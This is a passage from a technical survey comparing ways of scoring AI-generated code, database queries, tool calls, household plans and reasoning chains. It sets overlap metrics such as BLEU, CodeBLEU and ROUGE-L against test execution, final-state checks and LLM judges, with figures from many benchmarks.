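They concluded that a difference of less than five points out of 100 on CoNaLa, or less than two on Hearthstone, does not show with 95% certainty that programmers would prefer the higher-scoring system. Many papers of the time claimed progress based on smaller differences. These thresholds are too low for BLEU. It disagreed with the programmers on 12.0% of pairs of CoNaLa systems that were five to ten BLEU points apart, and on less than 5% only when the gap was more than ten points. On Hearthstone, it disagreed on 27.3% of pairs even when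 the gap was four points or more. The thresholds do hold for ROUGE-L, which disagreed with the programmers on 3.7% of CoNaLa pairs five to ten points apart and on no Hearthstone pairs two to four points apart.

Systems with nearly equal BLEU scores can also differ widely in quality. Codex and an older system called TranX had BLEU scores of 33.0 and 33.1 on CoNaLa, but the programmers' grades, converted to a scale of 100, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for TranX. Codex had the higher ROUGE-L score, but by less than four points.

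Average BLEU scores can also hide how useful a system is. One CoNaLa task is to join the strings "a", "b" and "c" into one. A system answered with code that builds a set from "a", "b" and "b", which is useless for the task but has a BLEU score of 48. A system that always wrote such code would average about 50. A system that solved half its tasks perfectly and scored 0 on the others would also average about 50, but programmers would find it far more useful.

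Evtikhiev and colleagues still saw reasons to keep overlap scores. Writing tests for each new programming language and type of task takes a lot of work. Weak models may also fail nearly every test, in which case the tests cannot rank them. And a program that fails may be nearly right. If the task is to remove empty entries from a dictionary, a program with one bracket too many is easier to repair than one that only lists the dictionary's values. The difficulty of ranking weak models matters much less than it did in 2022, because models have become much better at code. The effort of writing tests and the value of partial credit still matter, although a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee that a program is easier to repair.

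### What CodeBLEU adds

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, had already tried to adapt BLEU to code. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta = 1$$

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- $\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}$ compares single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as "return" or "int", five times the weight of other tokens.
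- $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares abstract syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a program. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring names.
- $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value from. It is the share of the reference's links between variables that also occur in the candidate.

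In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the average of a list, but the candidate returns the wrong variable, ending with "return x" instead of "return y". Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax match is 100. Only the data-flow score clearly reflects the error. With equal weights, CodeBLEU would stay above 70 even if that score fell to zero. CodeBLEU is a clearer improvement for correct programs, because renaming a variable doesn't lower the syntax or data-flow score.

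Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU with programmers' ratings of whole systems, without running the programs. Across three tasks, its correlation with the ratings was between 0.970 and 0.979, compared with 0.923 to 0.967 for BLEU. Each correlation is based on only three or four systems, so even a crude metric could correlate strongly. In the bug-fixing task, the weakest system had a BLEU score of 90.35, although only 3% of its outputs matched the reference exactly and programmers rated it 1.378 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its BLEU score was probably high because a bug fix changes very little, so a program that still contains the bug is nearly identical to the repaired one. The share of exact matches had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratings on this task, higher than BLEU or CodeBLEU.

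The agreement is far weaker for single programs. *MATCH* (2025) compares metrics on a dataset with about 24 generated programs and about 100 tests per task. The correlation with the share of tests a program passes was 0.128 for BLEU and 0.189 for CodeBLEU. So CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow parts help a little, but neither score predicts well whether a particular program works.

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) examined programs that run several threads at once. Such a program can work in one run and fail in the next, depending on the order in which its threads execute, so ordinary unit tests may miss the fault. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that checks all possible orders for errors, up to a set limit. They gave 115 Java problems to 23 language models and compared the pass rates with scores from a version of CodeBLEU that keeps only the syntax and data-flow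 parts.

Zephyr 7B scored higher on CodeBLEU than Phind-CodeLlama 34B (0.531 against 0.451) but solved far fewer problems (4 against 38). The four models that solved the most problems also had the four highest CodeBLEU scores, though GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were in reverse order. Across all 23 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.64 between CodeBLEU and problems solved. That is high enough to tell a very good model from a very poor one, but not to choose between two models in the middle.

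### How recent code papers use overlap

Researchers now evaluate generated code mainly by running tests on it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard and notes that CodeBLEU does not measure functional correctness. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BLEU among common metrics, but warns that different programs can do the same thing and that n-gram overlap does not show whether a program works.

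Some papers still use overlap scores as secondary measures. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, use pass@k as their main measure and CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L as complementary ones. *DevBench* (2026) reports pass@1 with two other similarity measures and an LLM judge's ratings. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) is perhaps the most careful in its use of overlap scores. Few programs pass all their tests early in training, which makes pass@1 hard to interpret, so the developers watch CodeBLEU, which changes more smoothly, for signs that training has become unstable. They never use it to decide which model to keep.

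### Google-BLEU on the results of a query-writing agent

When an agent queries a database, an evaluator can compare the query or the returned result with a reference. Comparing results seems safer, because differently written queries can return the same data. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, tested how well an overlap score works on such results.

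Prokopiou and colleagues' agent, LAST-CQ, translates questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, which store things and the relationships between them. A language model writes a query, and the agent checks against the database that the query is valid and returns a result. If not, a language model rewrites it using a hint. The researchers ran the agent with six language models on 2,471 questions about live databases from 16 domains.

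To score a result, they wrote it out as text and compared it with the reference query's result using *Google-BLEU*. For each n-gram length from 1 to 4, this score takes the smaller of precision and recall, and then averages the four values:

$$\text{Google-BLEU} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\min(P_n, R_n)$$

Recall is low when a result is much shorter than the reference, so including it makes a brevity penalty unnecessary. The average is arithmetic, so a result with no matching 4-gram can still score up to 0.75.

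They also used a stricter standard, *set-based F1*, which treats each result as a set of rows. A row counts as a match only if all its values are right, and the order of the rows does not matter. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are computed as in ROUGE, but over rows instead of n-grams.

Set-based F1 and Google-BLEU can disagree about the same query result. In an invented example, the correct result has two rows, "title Heat year 1995" and "title Jaws year 1975". A query that returns these rows in the opposite order has a set-based F1 of 1, but its Google-BLEU is 0.73 because the n-grams that run from one row into the next have changed. If another query returns the rows in the right order but with the years 1996 and 1976, its F1 is 0 because both rows are wrong. Its Google-BLEU is still 0.41, since the column names and film titles match.

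Both kinds of error occurred in practice:

| Google-BLEU compared with | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based F1 (1,917 results) | 65.9% of results | 3.1% of results |
| Results with exactly the right set of rows | Cannot occur | Average score 0.891 instead of 1 |
| Verdicts of an LLM judge | No figure published | The judge rated 33.9% of queries with partial overlap fully correct |

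Google-BLEU and set-based F1 had a correlation of 0.71, so results with more overlap tended to contain more correct rows. But Google-BLEU averaged 0.392 and F1 only 0.229. Prokopiou and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong rows that share words with the right ones, as in the example with the wrong years.

They attribute the scores below 1 for identical sets to the order of the rows, but this cannot be the whole explanation. They report that 2.9% of all results lost points in this way, and about 22.6% of all results were identical sets. If no other identical sets had lost points, the affected results would have to average about 0.15 to bring the average for identical sets down to 0.891. But reordering rows doesn't change which words appear, and the matching words alone guarantee a score of about 0.25. Repeated rows may also lower scores, because a set ignores them but they add words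 to the text.

The judge's verdicts are consistent with the row comparison because the judge applied a looser standard. For example, a query may return an extra column, or give a person's full name where the reference has only the surname. Set-based F1 then counts the row as wrong, although a user might consider the question answered. Google-BLEU gives such a result partial credit, which is too much if the rows must be identical and too little if the answer only has to be useful.

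### Full marks for answering when there is nothing to return

The correct result of a query is sometimes empty, as when a user asks which customers have overdue invoices and none do. The benchmark's scoring convention gave any non-empty result a Google-BLEU of 1 when the reference result was empty, so an agent that returned ten customers who had paid on time would have received the maximum score.

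The reference was empty for 230 of the 1,917 results (12.0%), but in 54 of these cases the query returned something. These 54 account for about 0.03 of the 0.16 gap between the average Google-BLEU and the average F1, so most of the gap has other causes.

But the convention changed which of two versions of the agent scored higher. LAST-CQ uses model-written hints that explain what is wrong with a query, while a simpler version uses the database's raw error message. LAST-CQ scored slightly higher on all 1,917 results (0.400 against 0.392) but slightly lower once the empty references were removed (0.350 against 0.365). LAST-CQ also loosens a query's conditions when the query returns nothing. This often helps, but when the correct result is empty, it can produce a wrong result that earns full marks.

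### How far the LAST-CQ evidence reaches

The 1,917 results come only from the simpler version with raw error messages, and only from cases in which the first query had failed a check, so they are not a random sample of the agent's work. The share of results on which the overlap score is too high could be quite different for queries that work at the first attempt. The results also pool the failures of six models, and Gemini Flash contributed 1,128 of them.

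The LLM judge also has weaknesses. It used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and received at most the first 500 characters of each result. One author labelled 122 results without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge was more lenient, rating 74.6% of them at least partly correct compared with the author's 65.6%. It gave partial credit to 15 of the 42 results that the author called incorrect. The author was the only annotator, so we can't tell how far a second person would have agreed.

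The judge was stricter than the human about full correctness, calling 41 of the 122 results fully correct compared with the human's 57. The leniency is therefore no reason to dismiss the finding that 33.9% of queries with partial overlap were fully correct. However, the 122 results came from only two models and from queries that needed correction, so they cannot give a better estimate for the whole set.

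Agreement between model judges could not replace the human check, because two models can agree when they make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, a larger model, gave the same verdict as GPT-4o-mini on 81.6% of 500 results, but the human agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 64.8% of the 122 results. The samples differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Overlap scores worked better for roughly ranking models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 were the top three by both Google-BLEU and the judge's verdicts, though in a different order.

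### When running the code gives the wrong verdict

Checking by execution also requires a criterion for success, and a weak criterion can be as misleading as an overlap score. Prokopiou and colleagues' headline result is that LAST-CQ recovered 91.7% of the queries that had failed at first, but they counted a query as recovered if it returned anything at all. Only about 21% of the corrected queries had a Google-BLEU of at least 0.999, which they use as a stand-in for an exact match with the reference result.

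Comparing the result with a reference result is stricter, but two different queries can return the same result by accident. In an example from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a query lacked the DISTINCT instruction, which removes duplicates. The query returned the right result and passed because the test database contained no duplicates, but it would fail on a database that did.

The reference query can also be wrong. *SpotIt* (2025) uses a program that searches for a database on which two queries give different results. In one case from BIRD, a benchmark for SQL database queries, the generated query and the reference had both returned the same date. The program found a database on which their results differed, and the reference query turned out to be wrong.

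In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) estimated how often queries match the reference by accident. They had a language model create a second database for each question and counted a query as correct only if its results matched those of the reference query on both databases. When GPT-4.1-mini created the databases, five systems that had scored between 66.8% and 72.1% on BIRD lost 6.3 to 9.1 percentage points, but their order stayed the same. On Spider, an older benchmark, two systems with nearly equal scores changed places. The method may have unfairly rejected some queries, because it assumes that the reference query is correct and a generated database can contain unrealistic data.

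Result comparison can also reject correct queries. *The Stochastic Shift* studies databases where a query can call a language model, for example to select reviews that sound angry. Result comparison accepted only 36.0% of the correct queries on one such system and 25.0% on another.

For ordinary programs, the main danger is that the tests leave out the input on which a program fails. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for such gaps in the official tests of AtCoder, a site for programming contests. They had coding agents write new tests from a problem statement and one correct solution. A program counted as faulty only if it failed on an input that the problem allows, and they used eight accepted solutions to determine the right output. Of 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, at least 906 (4.4%) were faulty. People wrote these programs,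 so the rate for language models may be different. If only one set of tests is used, the official set is still better than the agents' set, because it also caught errors that the agents' tests missed.

Adding tests can reduce false acceptances but not false rejections, whereas adding references mostly reduces false rejections. An extra test can make a wrong program fail, but it can't help a correct program that has failed another test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), additional tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% on average. For 134 of the 257 problems with new tests, however, some solutions that were supposed to be correct now failed. Some of the new tests were too strict, but a new test can also expose a real mistake in a solution previously thought correct.

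*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that unchecked test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, mostly because the tests' expected outputs were wrong. A simple remedy is to run the tests on solutions known to be correct and discard any suite that rejects them. The suites that passed this check rejected at most about 5% of correct solutions and still caught 83% to 100% of wrong ones.

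Wrong programs can be rare among those that pass well-made tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 bug fixes by language models that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix. Four (1.85%) were wrong. The other 212 were correct, but BLEU would have scored each of them lower for not matching the reference.

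## Tool calls and action plans compared with a reference

An evaluator can rerun a program but usually cannot repeat an agent's real payment or email to check its effect. Many benchmarks therefore record what the agent did and compare the record with a reference. Overlap scores are one way to make this comparison.

A *tool call* consists of the name of a tool and a set of arguments, each with a name and a value. An agent that moves a meeting might call `update_event` with the arguments `person = Dana` and `day = Tuesday`. Longer tasks need several calls, and later calls often use the results of earlier ones. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, write such a plan as

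$$\mathcal{P} = \left[\,t_1(\{a_1^k = v_1^k\}_k),\ \ldots,\ t_m(\{a_m^k = v_m^k\}_k)\,\right]$$

where $t_j$ is the j-th tool and $a_j^k$ and $v_j^k$ are the name and value of its k-th argument. A *trajectory* is a fuller record that also contains what the agent saw after each action and often its reasoning.

The evaluator has to decide which parts of the record must match. Two of the scores that Ma and colleagues use compare only the names of tools and arguments. An agent that moved Dana's meeting to Thursday instead of Tuesday would get full marks on both.

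### Exact values and free text

How closely an argument's value should match the reference depends on what the argument is for. If an account number, a date or an amount differs at all, the call is normally wrong. But most differences in a message to a colleague are harmless. For example, "Running ten minutes late" and "I'll be there ten minutes late" mean the same thing.

The same exact value can be written in several formats, such as "April 1, 2023" and "2023-04-01". An evaluator can convert these to a single format and compare them without a similarity score. Free text is harder to evaluate because it can also contain exact values. A message that gives the wrong meeting time is wrong even if the rest of it matches the reference.

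### UniToolCall's fallback to ROUGE-L

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to both kinds of argument. It converts seven public benchmarks into one format, which left 6,163 conversations, and scores each call in up to two steps.

1. They normalize the call and the reference, then look for an exact match. Normalization unifies date formats, treats "40.7128" as text and as a number alike, and removes capitals, punctuation, articles and spaces, so that "A black cat" equals "blackcat". The aim is to forgive differences in format without forgiving wrong values.
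2. If the exact match fails but the tool name is right, they compute ROUGE-L between the arguments and the reference. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a match.

They call the second step "semantic matching", although ROUGE-L compares words rather than meanings. They don't explain why they chose 0.7, and they don't report testing it against human judgment or the effects of the calls.

Suppose a calendar tool takes an instruction as free text, and the reference is "move the meeting with Dana to Tuesday at 3 pm". If the agent writes "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", nine of the ten words still match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.9 and the call passes. With one wrong word, a text of $L$ words scores $1 - 1/L$, which is at least 0.75 and passes whenever the text has four or more words. "Move the meeting with Alex to Thursday at 5 pm" gets the person, day and hour wrong but scores exactly 0.7, which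 still passes. The correct instruction "reschedule the Dana meeting for 3 pm on Tuesday" has only four matching words in order, so it scores 0.42 and fails.

Putting the day in a separate argument would solve this if the evaluator compared arguments one at a time, because "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have a ROUGE-L of 0. It may not help if the evaluator joins all the arguments into one text. For example, if the arguments of a bank transfer are "from 1001 to 2002 amount 500 currency EUR", a call with the wrong recipient and amount still matches six of the eight tokens, for a ROUGE-L of 0.75. Liang and colleagues say they compare "the prediction and the reference" but don't specify which method they use.

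Their benchmark excludes any tool whose definition mentions a date, a time, a schedule or something similar, because some of the source benchmarks convert "tomorrow" into a date and others keep the word. This also removes one kind of argument for which ROUGE-L is risky, but identifiers and amounts remain.

The ROUGE-L fallback has a large effect on the published scores. On tasks that need a single call, the model that Liang and colleagues trained got all arguments right 27.1% of the time under exact matching and 48.6% with the fallback, so 44% of the accepted calls passed only because of it. Some of these must be correct. For example, "New York" scores 0.8 against the reference "New York City" and is usually an acceptable answer. But unless someone checks the calls that only ROUGE-L accepted, we can't tell whether 27.1% or 48.6% is closer to the model's true accuracy.

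The choice affects model rankings much less. Among the eight models in the main comparison, the fallback swaps only Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B on single-call tasks, and only one neighbouring pair on tasks with several calls.

### ToolSandbox and API-Bank limit ROUGE-L to written text

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, use ROUGE-L much more narrowly. Their benchmark, built at Apple, has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent operates a simulated phone and talks to a user played by a language model. Each scenario has *milestones*, which are events that must happen. If a user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off, the milestones are:

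- the settings show that mobile service is on;
- the agent has looked up the contact, before or after turning on the service;
- the agent has then called the messaging tool with the correct arguments;
- the message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the expected text.

Each milestone gets a score between 0 and 1. For the last one, the evaluator checks whether the phone number matches exactly, compares the text by ROUGE-L, and takes the geometric mean of the two scores. A perfect text sent to the wrong number therefore scores $\sqrt{0 \times 1} = 0$. But if the agent sends the sentence about Dana's meeting to the right number with the wrong day, "Thursday", it still scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0.9} = 0.95$.

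The score for the whole scenario is the average over its milestones, or zero if the agent does something the scenario forbids. Lu and colleagues report these averages and set no pass mark. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), following earlier work, counts a scenario as a success if it scores above 0.55. The scenario with the "Thursday" message would pass easily. It scores 0.99 if the other three milestones are fully met, and 0.74 if the wrong text also makes the third milestone fail. Regardless of ROUGE-L, a pass mark of 0.55 can also count a scenario as a success when the agent hasn't completed the task, since an agent that meets the first two of three milestones and misses the last scores 0.67.

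ROUGE-L probably has little influence on ToolSandbox's averages. Only 40 milestones constrain the text of a message, compared with 152 that constrain the time of a reminder and 136 that constrain the Wi-Fi setting. A reminder's time is also in a separate field from its text, so an evaluator can check the time exactly.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) evaluates agents on 314 dialogues with 753 calls to 73 tools. A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same results. ROUGE-L is used only to score the model's subsequent reply to the user, with no threshold. An agent that wrongly moved Dana's meeting to Thursday would therefore fail on the call, but a reply with the wrong day could still score 0.9 on ROUGE-L.

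Because API-Bank reports the two scores separately, we can see how far apart they are:

| Model | Correct calls | ROUGE-L of replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2% | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2% | 0.427 |
| Lynx-7B | 39.6% | 0.379 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 16.4% | 0.219 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.2% | 0.032 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.6% | 0.081 |

GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5, but its replies overlapped less with the references, so someone choosing between the two by overlap would have picked GPT-3.5. ChatGLM and Alpaca were almost equally good at calling tools, yet their ROUGE-L scores differ by a factor of seven. Ranking the models by correct calls and by ROUGE-L still gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The disagreements don't prove that ROUGE-L misjudged the replies, since a model can write a good reply after a bad call and vice versa.

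### Household plans and the order of steps

Overlap can also compare whole plans, with each action treated as one unit. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, did this for VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They asked language models for plans to carry out tasks such as "make breakfast" and compared them with plans written by people. The score for a plan $A$ and a reference $B$ is

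$$\text{score}(A, B) = \frac{\text{LCS}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common sequence of steps. This is ROUGE-L applied to steps instead of words, except that it divides by the length of the longer plan.

Comparing a plan with a reference is difficult because steps often have no single correct order. Suppose the reference is to open the fridge, grab the milk, close the fridge, fill the coffee maker, plug it in and switch it on. An agent that makes the coffee first and then gets the milk achieves the same result, but it scores 0.5 because only three of the six steps match in order. An agent that forgets to open the fridge scores 5/6 = 0.83, although it fails at its first step because it can't take milk out of a closed fridge.

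When Huang and colleagues compared different human-written plans for the same task, no pair scored above 0.489. A cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every one of these plans when another person's plan was the reference. Most tasks had only one human plan to compare with, and the researchers called the score an imperfect proxy. They kept it for part of their analysis because human evaluation was too expensive to repeat throughout, and because earlier work on VirtualHome had found that the score correlated with human ratings.

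For their main methods, they asked crowd workers whether the plans would accomplish the task. The largest models could write plans that were indistinguishable from human ones, but the simulator often could not carry them out. The researchers then replaced each step with the most similar action the simulator allowed and made some other changes. The share of executable plans rose from 18% to 79%, but the raters judged fewer plans correct. Plans can therefore become easier to execute but less likely to accomplish the task, and a single similarity score cannot show both changes.

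*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) compares each plan with every available solution for the task and keeps the best score. The original collection had about 25 examples per activity, so this should prevent many correct plans from being rejected, but it does not address the plan that leaves the fridge closed. *E2CL* (2024) still uses the common-subsequence score and describes it as reflecting whether a plan is correct.

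ToolSandbox's milestones handle order more efficiently. The evaluator specifies only which events must come before which others, and accepts any order that meets those constraints. In the breakfast example, the milk steps have a fixed order among themselves, and so do the coffee steps. If nothing else constrains them, there are 20 ways to interleave the two groups. One set of milestones covers all 20, whereas a comparison with complete plans would need 20 references. However, Lu and colleagues write that creating milestones takes many iterations and a deep knowledge of the tools, which makes it hard to add more scenarios.

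### Matching calls, outputs and final states

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in evaluation from checking whether single calls are correct to checking whether the agent completes its task. The stricter of these methods avoid many of the errors of overlap scores but have others.

*Exact matching* correctly rejects the call with "Thursday", but it also rejects "New York" when the reference has "New York City". *MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses exact matching at each turn of a conversation, and replaces the agent's earlier turns with the correct ones before asking for the next call. This makes the test stable and easy to run, since no tools have to be executed. However, the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes, and it gets no credit for reaching the goal in another way.

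*Structural matching* splits a call into its parts before comparing them, so argument order and spacing don't matter. ToolSandbox uses this method for tool calls. The method avoids some false rejections caused by formatting, but the evaluator still has to decide how to compare the values.

*Comparing outputs* means running the reference calls and checking whether the same results appear in the agent's conversation. *T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer service tasks in 25 settings, such as booking a flight together with a hotel. A conversation passes only if the agent called every tool in the reference with all the reference arguments and every reference output appears exactly in the conversation.

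Completing a whole task is much harder than naming the right tools. The best of twelve models, Gemma4-31B, made 96.1% of the reference tool calls when only the tool's name had to match, found 89.5% of the arguments, and reproduced 82.9% of the outputs. But it passed all three attempts on only 41.1% of tasks, and at least one of the three on 61.3%. A model can therefore score high on individual calls and arguments and still fail many tasks, because one missing call or argument is enough to fail a conversation.

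An LLM judge gave the same model 4.95 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.99 for coherence. It gave GPT-5.4 nearly the same coherence score (4.98), although that model passed all three attempts only 21.0% of the time. The judge's scores were probably too high to help tell these agents apart. But the pass rule can be too strict. An agent that finds the right hotel with a different search filter produces a different output and fails, even if the customer gets the room they wanted.

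The rule also allows additions, as long as everything in the reference is present. An agent that books the right hotel and then a second one by mistake can still pass.

*Checking the final state* would catch the second booking. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service dialogues, compares a hash of the final database, a short code derived from its data, with the hash of the correct database. The agent may take any route to that final state. But changing a single stored character changes the hash, so this method suits identifiers and amounts better than free text. For example, if the agent has to enter a reason for a refund, two equally good reasons would give different hashes unless the evaluator leaves that field out.

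*Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) uses a graded version of the same idea for household plans. It argues that comparing common subsequences doesn't assess a plan as a whole or show whether the agent chose the right one of two objects with the same name. Its method instead runs the plan as far as it will go and describes the resulting home as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations between them as edges. It divides the number of nodes shared by this graph and the correct one by the number that appear in at least one of them, does the same for edges, and averages the two ratios.

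Comparing final states allows for different orders of steps. However, if the graphs include every object in the home, most objects will match because the agent had no reason to touch them. An agent that wrongly leaves the milk in the fridge would then lose very little of its score, just as one wrong word barely lowers the score of a long text. Final states are also hard to use when a task is open-ended. Huang and colleagues considered comparing them but decided against it because the starting state would have to be fixed, which did not suit many of their tasks.

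Checking an agent's actions can also reward it for doing nothing. Some ToolSandbox scenarios are impossible to complete, and the agent loses all credit on them if it calls a tool with invented information. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on these scenarios and GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that need several calls, however, Mistral-7B scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Lu and colleagues attribute such results to weak models' failure to call tools at all.

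### Real successes that rule-based checks reject

Benchmarks for web agents usually judge success with a rule for each task, such as a check that the agent posted a comment on a particular listing. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such rules are right. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents based on four language models, working on tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts examined the actions and screenshots in each trajectory and decided whether the agent had succeeded. A second expert labelled part of the data and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

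The rules passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts judged successful, but 83.8% of the trajectories they passed were real successes. The rules probably missed some successes partly because the author of a rule can't anticipate every acceptable outcome. For example, if a user wants to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone, the agent may find a suitable listing that the author did not have in mind.

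Lù and colleagues also tested LLM judges on the same trajectories. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the number of successes each method reports divided by the number the experts found. This ratio equals recall divided by precision.

| Method | Accepted trajectories that were real successes (precision) | Real successes accepted (recall) | Reported successes relative to real ones |
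|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| Judge with GPT-4o, given the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Judge with Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |
| Older judge design with GPT-4o, given a caption of the final screen | 67.7% | 71.9% | 1.06 |

The rules understate the agents' success rate by about a third, and the first two judges overstate it. The judge in the last row gives almost the right rate, but only because its errors cancel out. It rejects 28% of the real successes, and 32% of the attempts it accepts are failures.

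These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and judges built on current models may well be more precise. Newer models don't improve the rules. Some researchers have also used the rules' results as the correct answers when evaluating judges. Lù and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the best LLM judge agreed with one benchmark's rules 80.6% of the time. If those rules reject many real successes, the judge was probably right in some of the cases where they disagreed.

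Task success also doesn't measure what else the agent did, so the experts separately labelled side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was almost useless for finding them. Across four versions of its input, at most 7.2% of the trajectories it flagged had a side effect according to the experts.

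## Written reasoning steps checked against human error labels

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act or answer. As with the hotel agent that misread its deadline, a *chain* (the sequence of written steps) can contain a bad step and still end in the right answer. Suppose a square garden has sides of 4 metres and turf costs 3 euros per square metre. What does it cost to cover the garden? The reference chain is "the area is 4 times 4 or 16 so the turf costs 16 times 3 or 48 euros". Here are three other chains, scored by hand as before:

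| Chain | Final answer | Reasoning | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the perimeter is 4 times 4 or 16 so the turf costs 16 times 3 or 48 euros" | Right | Wrong | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| "the area is 4 times 4 or 16 so the turf costs 16 times 3 or 38 euros" | Wrong | Wrong | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| "one row of 4 square metres costs 12 euros and 4 rows cost 48 euros" | Right | Right | 0.24 | 0 |

The first chain confuses the perimeter with the area. The two numbers happen to be equal for a square with 4-metre sides, but the same reasoning would fail for any other size. An evaluator who compares only final answers would accept this chain and reject the second. The two faulty chains get equally high overlap scores, and the only sound chain scores far lower.

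### ROSCOE's error types and labelled chains

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, tested how well automatic scores detect errors in chains written by language models. They read model-written explanations and sorted the errors into nine types:

- *Factuality*: the chain contradicts the problem, for example by naming the wrong person.
- *Hallucination*: it adds irrelevant or wrong information that the problem doesn't contain.
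- *Missing step*: it leaves out something needed to reach the right answer.
- *Coherency*: its steps contradict each other or don't follow.
- *Commonsense*: it gets general knowledge wrong, such as the number of inches in a foot.
- *Arithmetic*: it miscalculates, as in 20 × 20 = 40.
- *Redundancy*: it includes true information that the question doesn't require.
- *Repetition*: it restates an earlier step.
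- *Grammar*: its language is faulty or unnatural.

A chain with an error of the last three types can still be perfectly good reasoning, which matters for reading the results.

Five experts labelled 965 reasoning chains from five datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions that require counting or calculating from a passage. e-SNLI requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, while COSMOS and SemEval require everyday inferences from a story. GPT-3 wrote all the chains except those for GSM8K, which came from an earlier study.

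Anonymous crowd workers labeled the chains poorly even at more than $30 an hour, and the experts needed about two and a half minutes per chain. Missing steps were the most common error, with 109 cases in 210 DROP chains and 81 in 200 GSM8K chains. Arithmetic errors occurred in only ten of the 965 chains, so any result about them is uncertain.

### Somers' D

Golovneva and colleagues measured agreement between a score and the labels with *Somers' D*. Take every pair of chains in which one has a given error and the other doesn't. Then

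$$D = P(\text{chain without the error scores higher}) - P(\text{chain with the error scores higher})$$

A value of 1 means the chain without the error always scores higher, 0 means the score does no better than guessing, and a negative value means chains with the error tend to score higher.

With yes-or-no labels, Somers' D contains the same information as AUROC, because AUROC = (1 + D)/2 when ties count as half. In the earlier AUROC example, D is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

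The general definition divides one Kendall's τ by another:

$$D(Y|X) = \frac{\tau(X,Y)}{\tau(X,X)}$$

where $X$ is the error label and $Y$ the score. The division is necessary because most pairs of chains have the same label. Seven of the 200 GSM8K chains contain an arithmetic error, so only 7 × 193 = 1,351 of the 19,900 possible pairs differ in that label. Even a perfect score would have a τ of only 0.07 without the division.

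### Overlap with the problem text

The paper's main table compares each chain with the problem it is meant to solve, because an evaluator often has no reference chain. It reports only the highest statistically significant D over all error types:

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | Error type | Best ROSCOE measure | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.278 | Factuality | 0.824 | Redundancy |
| GSM8K | 0.252 | Missing step | 0.638 | Redundancy |
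| e-SNLI | 0.557 | Missing step | 0.799 | Hallucination |
| COSMOS | −0.441 | Grammar | 0.658 | Redundancy |
| SemEval | −0.478 | Redundancy | 0.535 | Redundancy |

On DROP and GSM8K, a D of 0.25 to 0.28 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, slightly better than guessing. The negative values on COSMOS and SemEval are ROUGE-L's best significant results on those datasets. Its D for redundancy on COSMOS was even lower, at −0.637.

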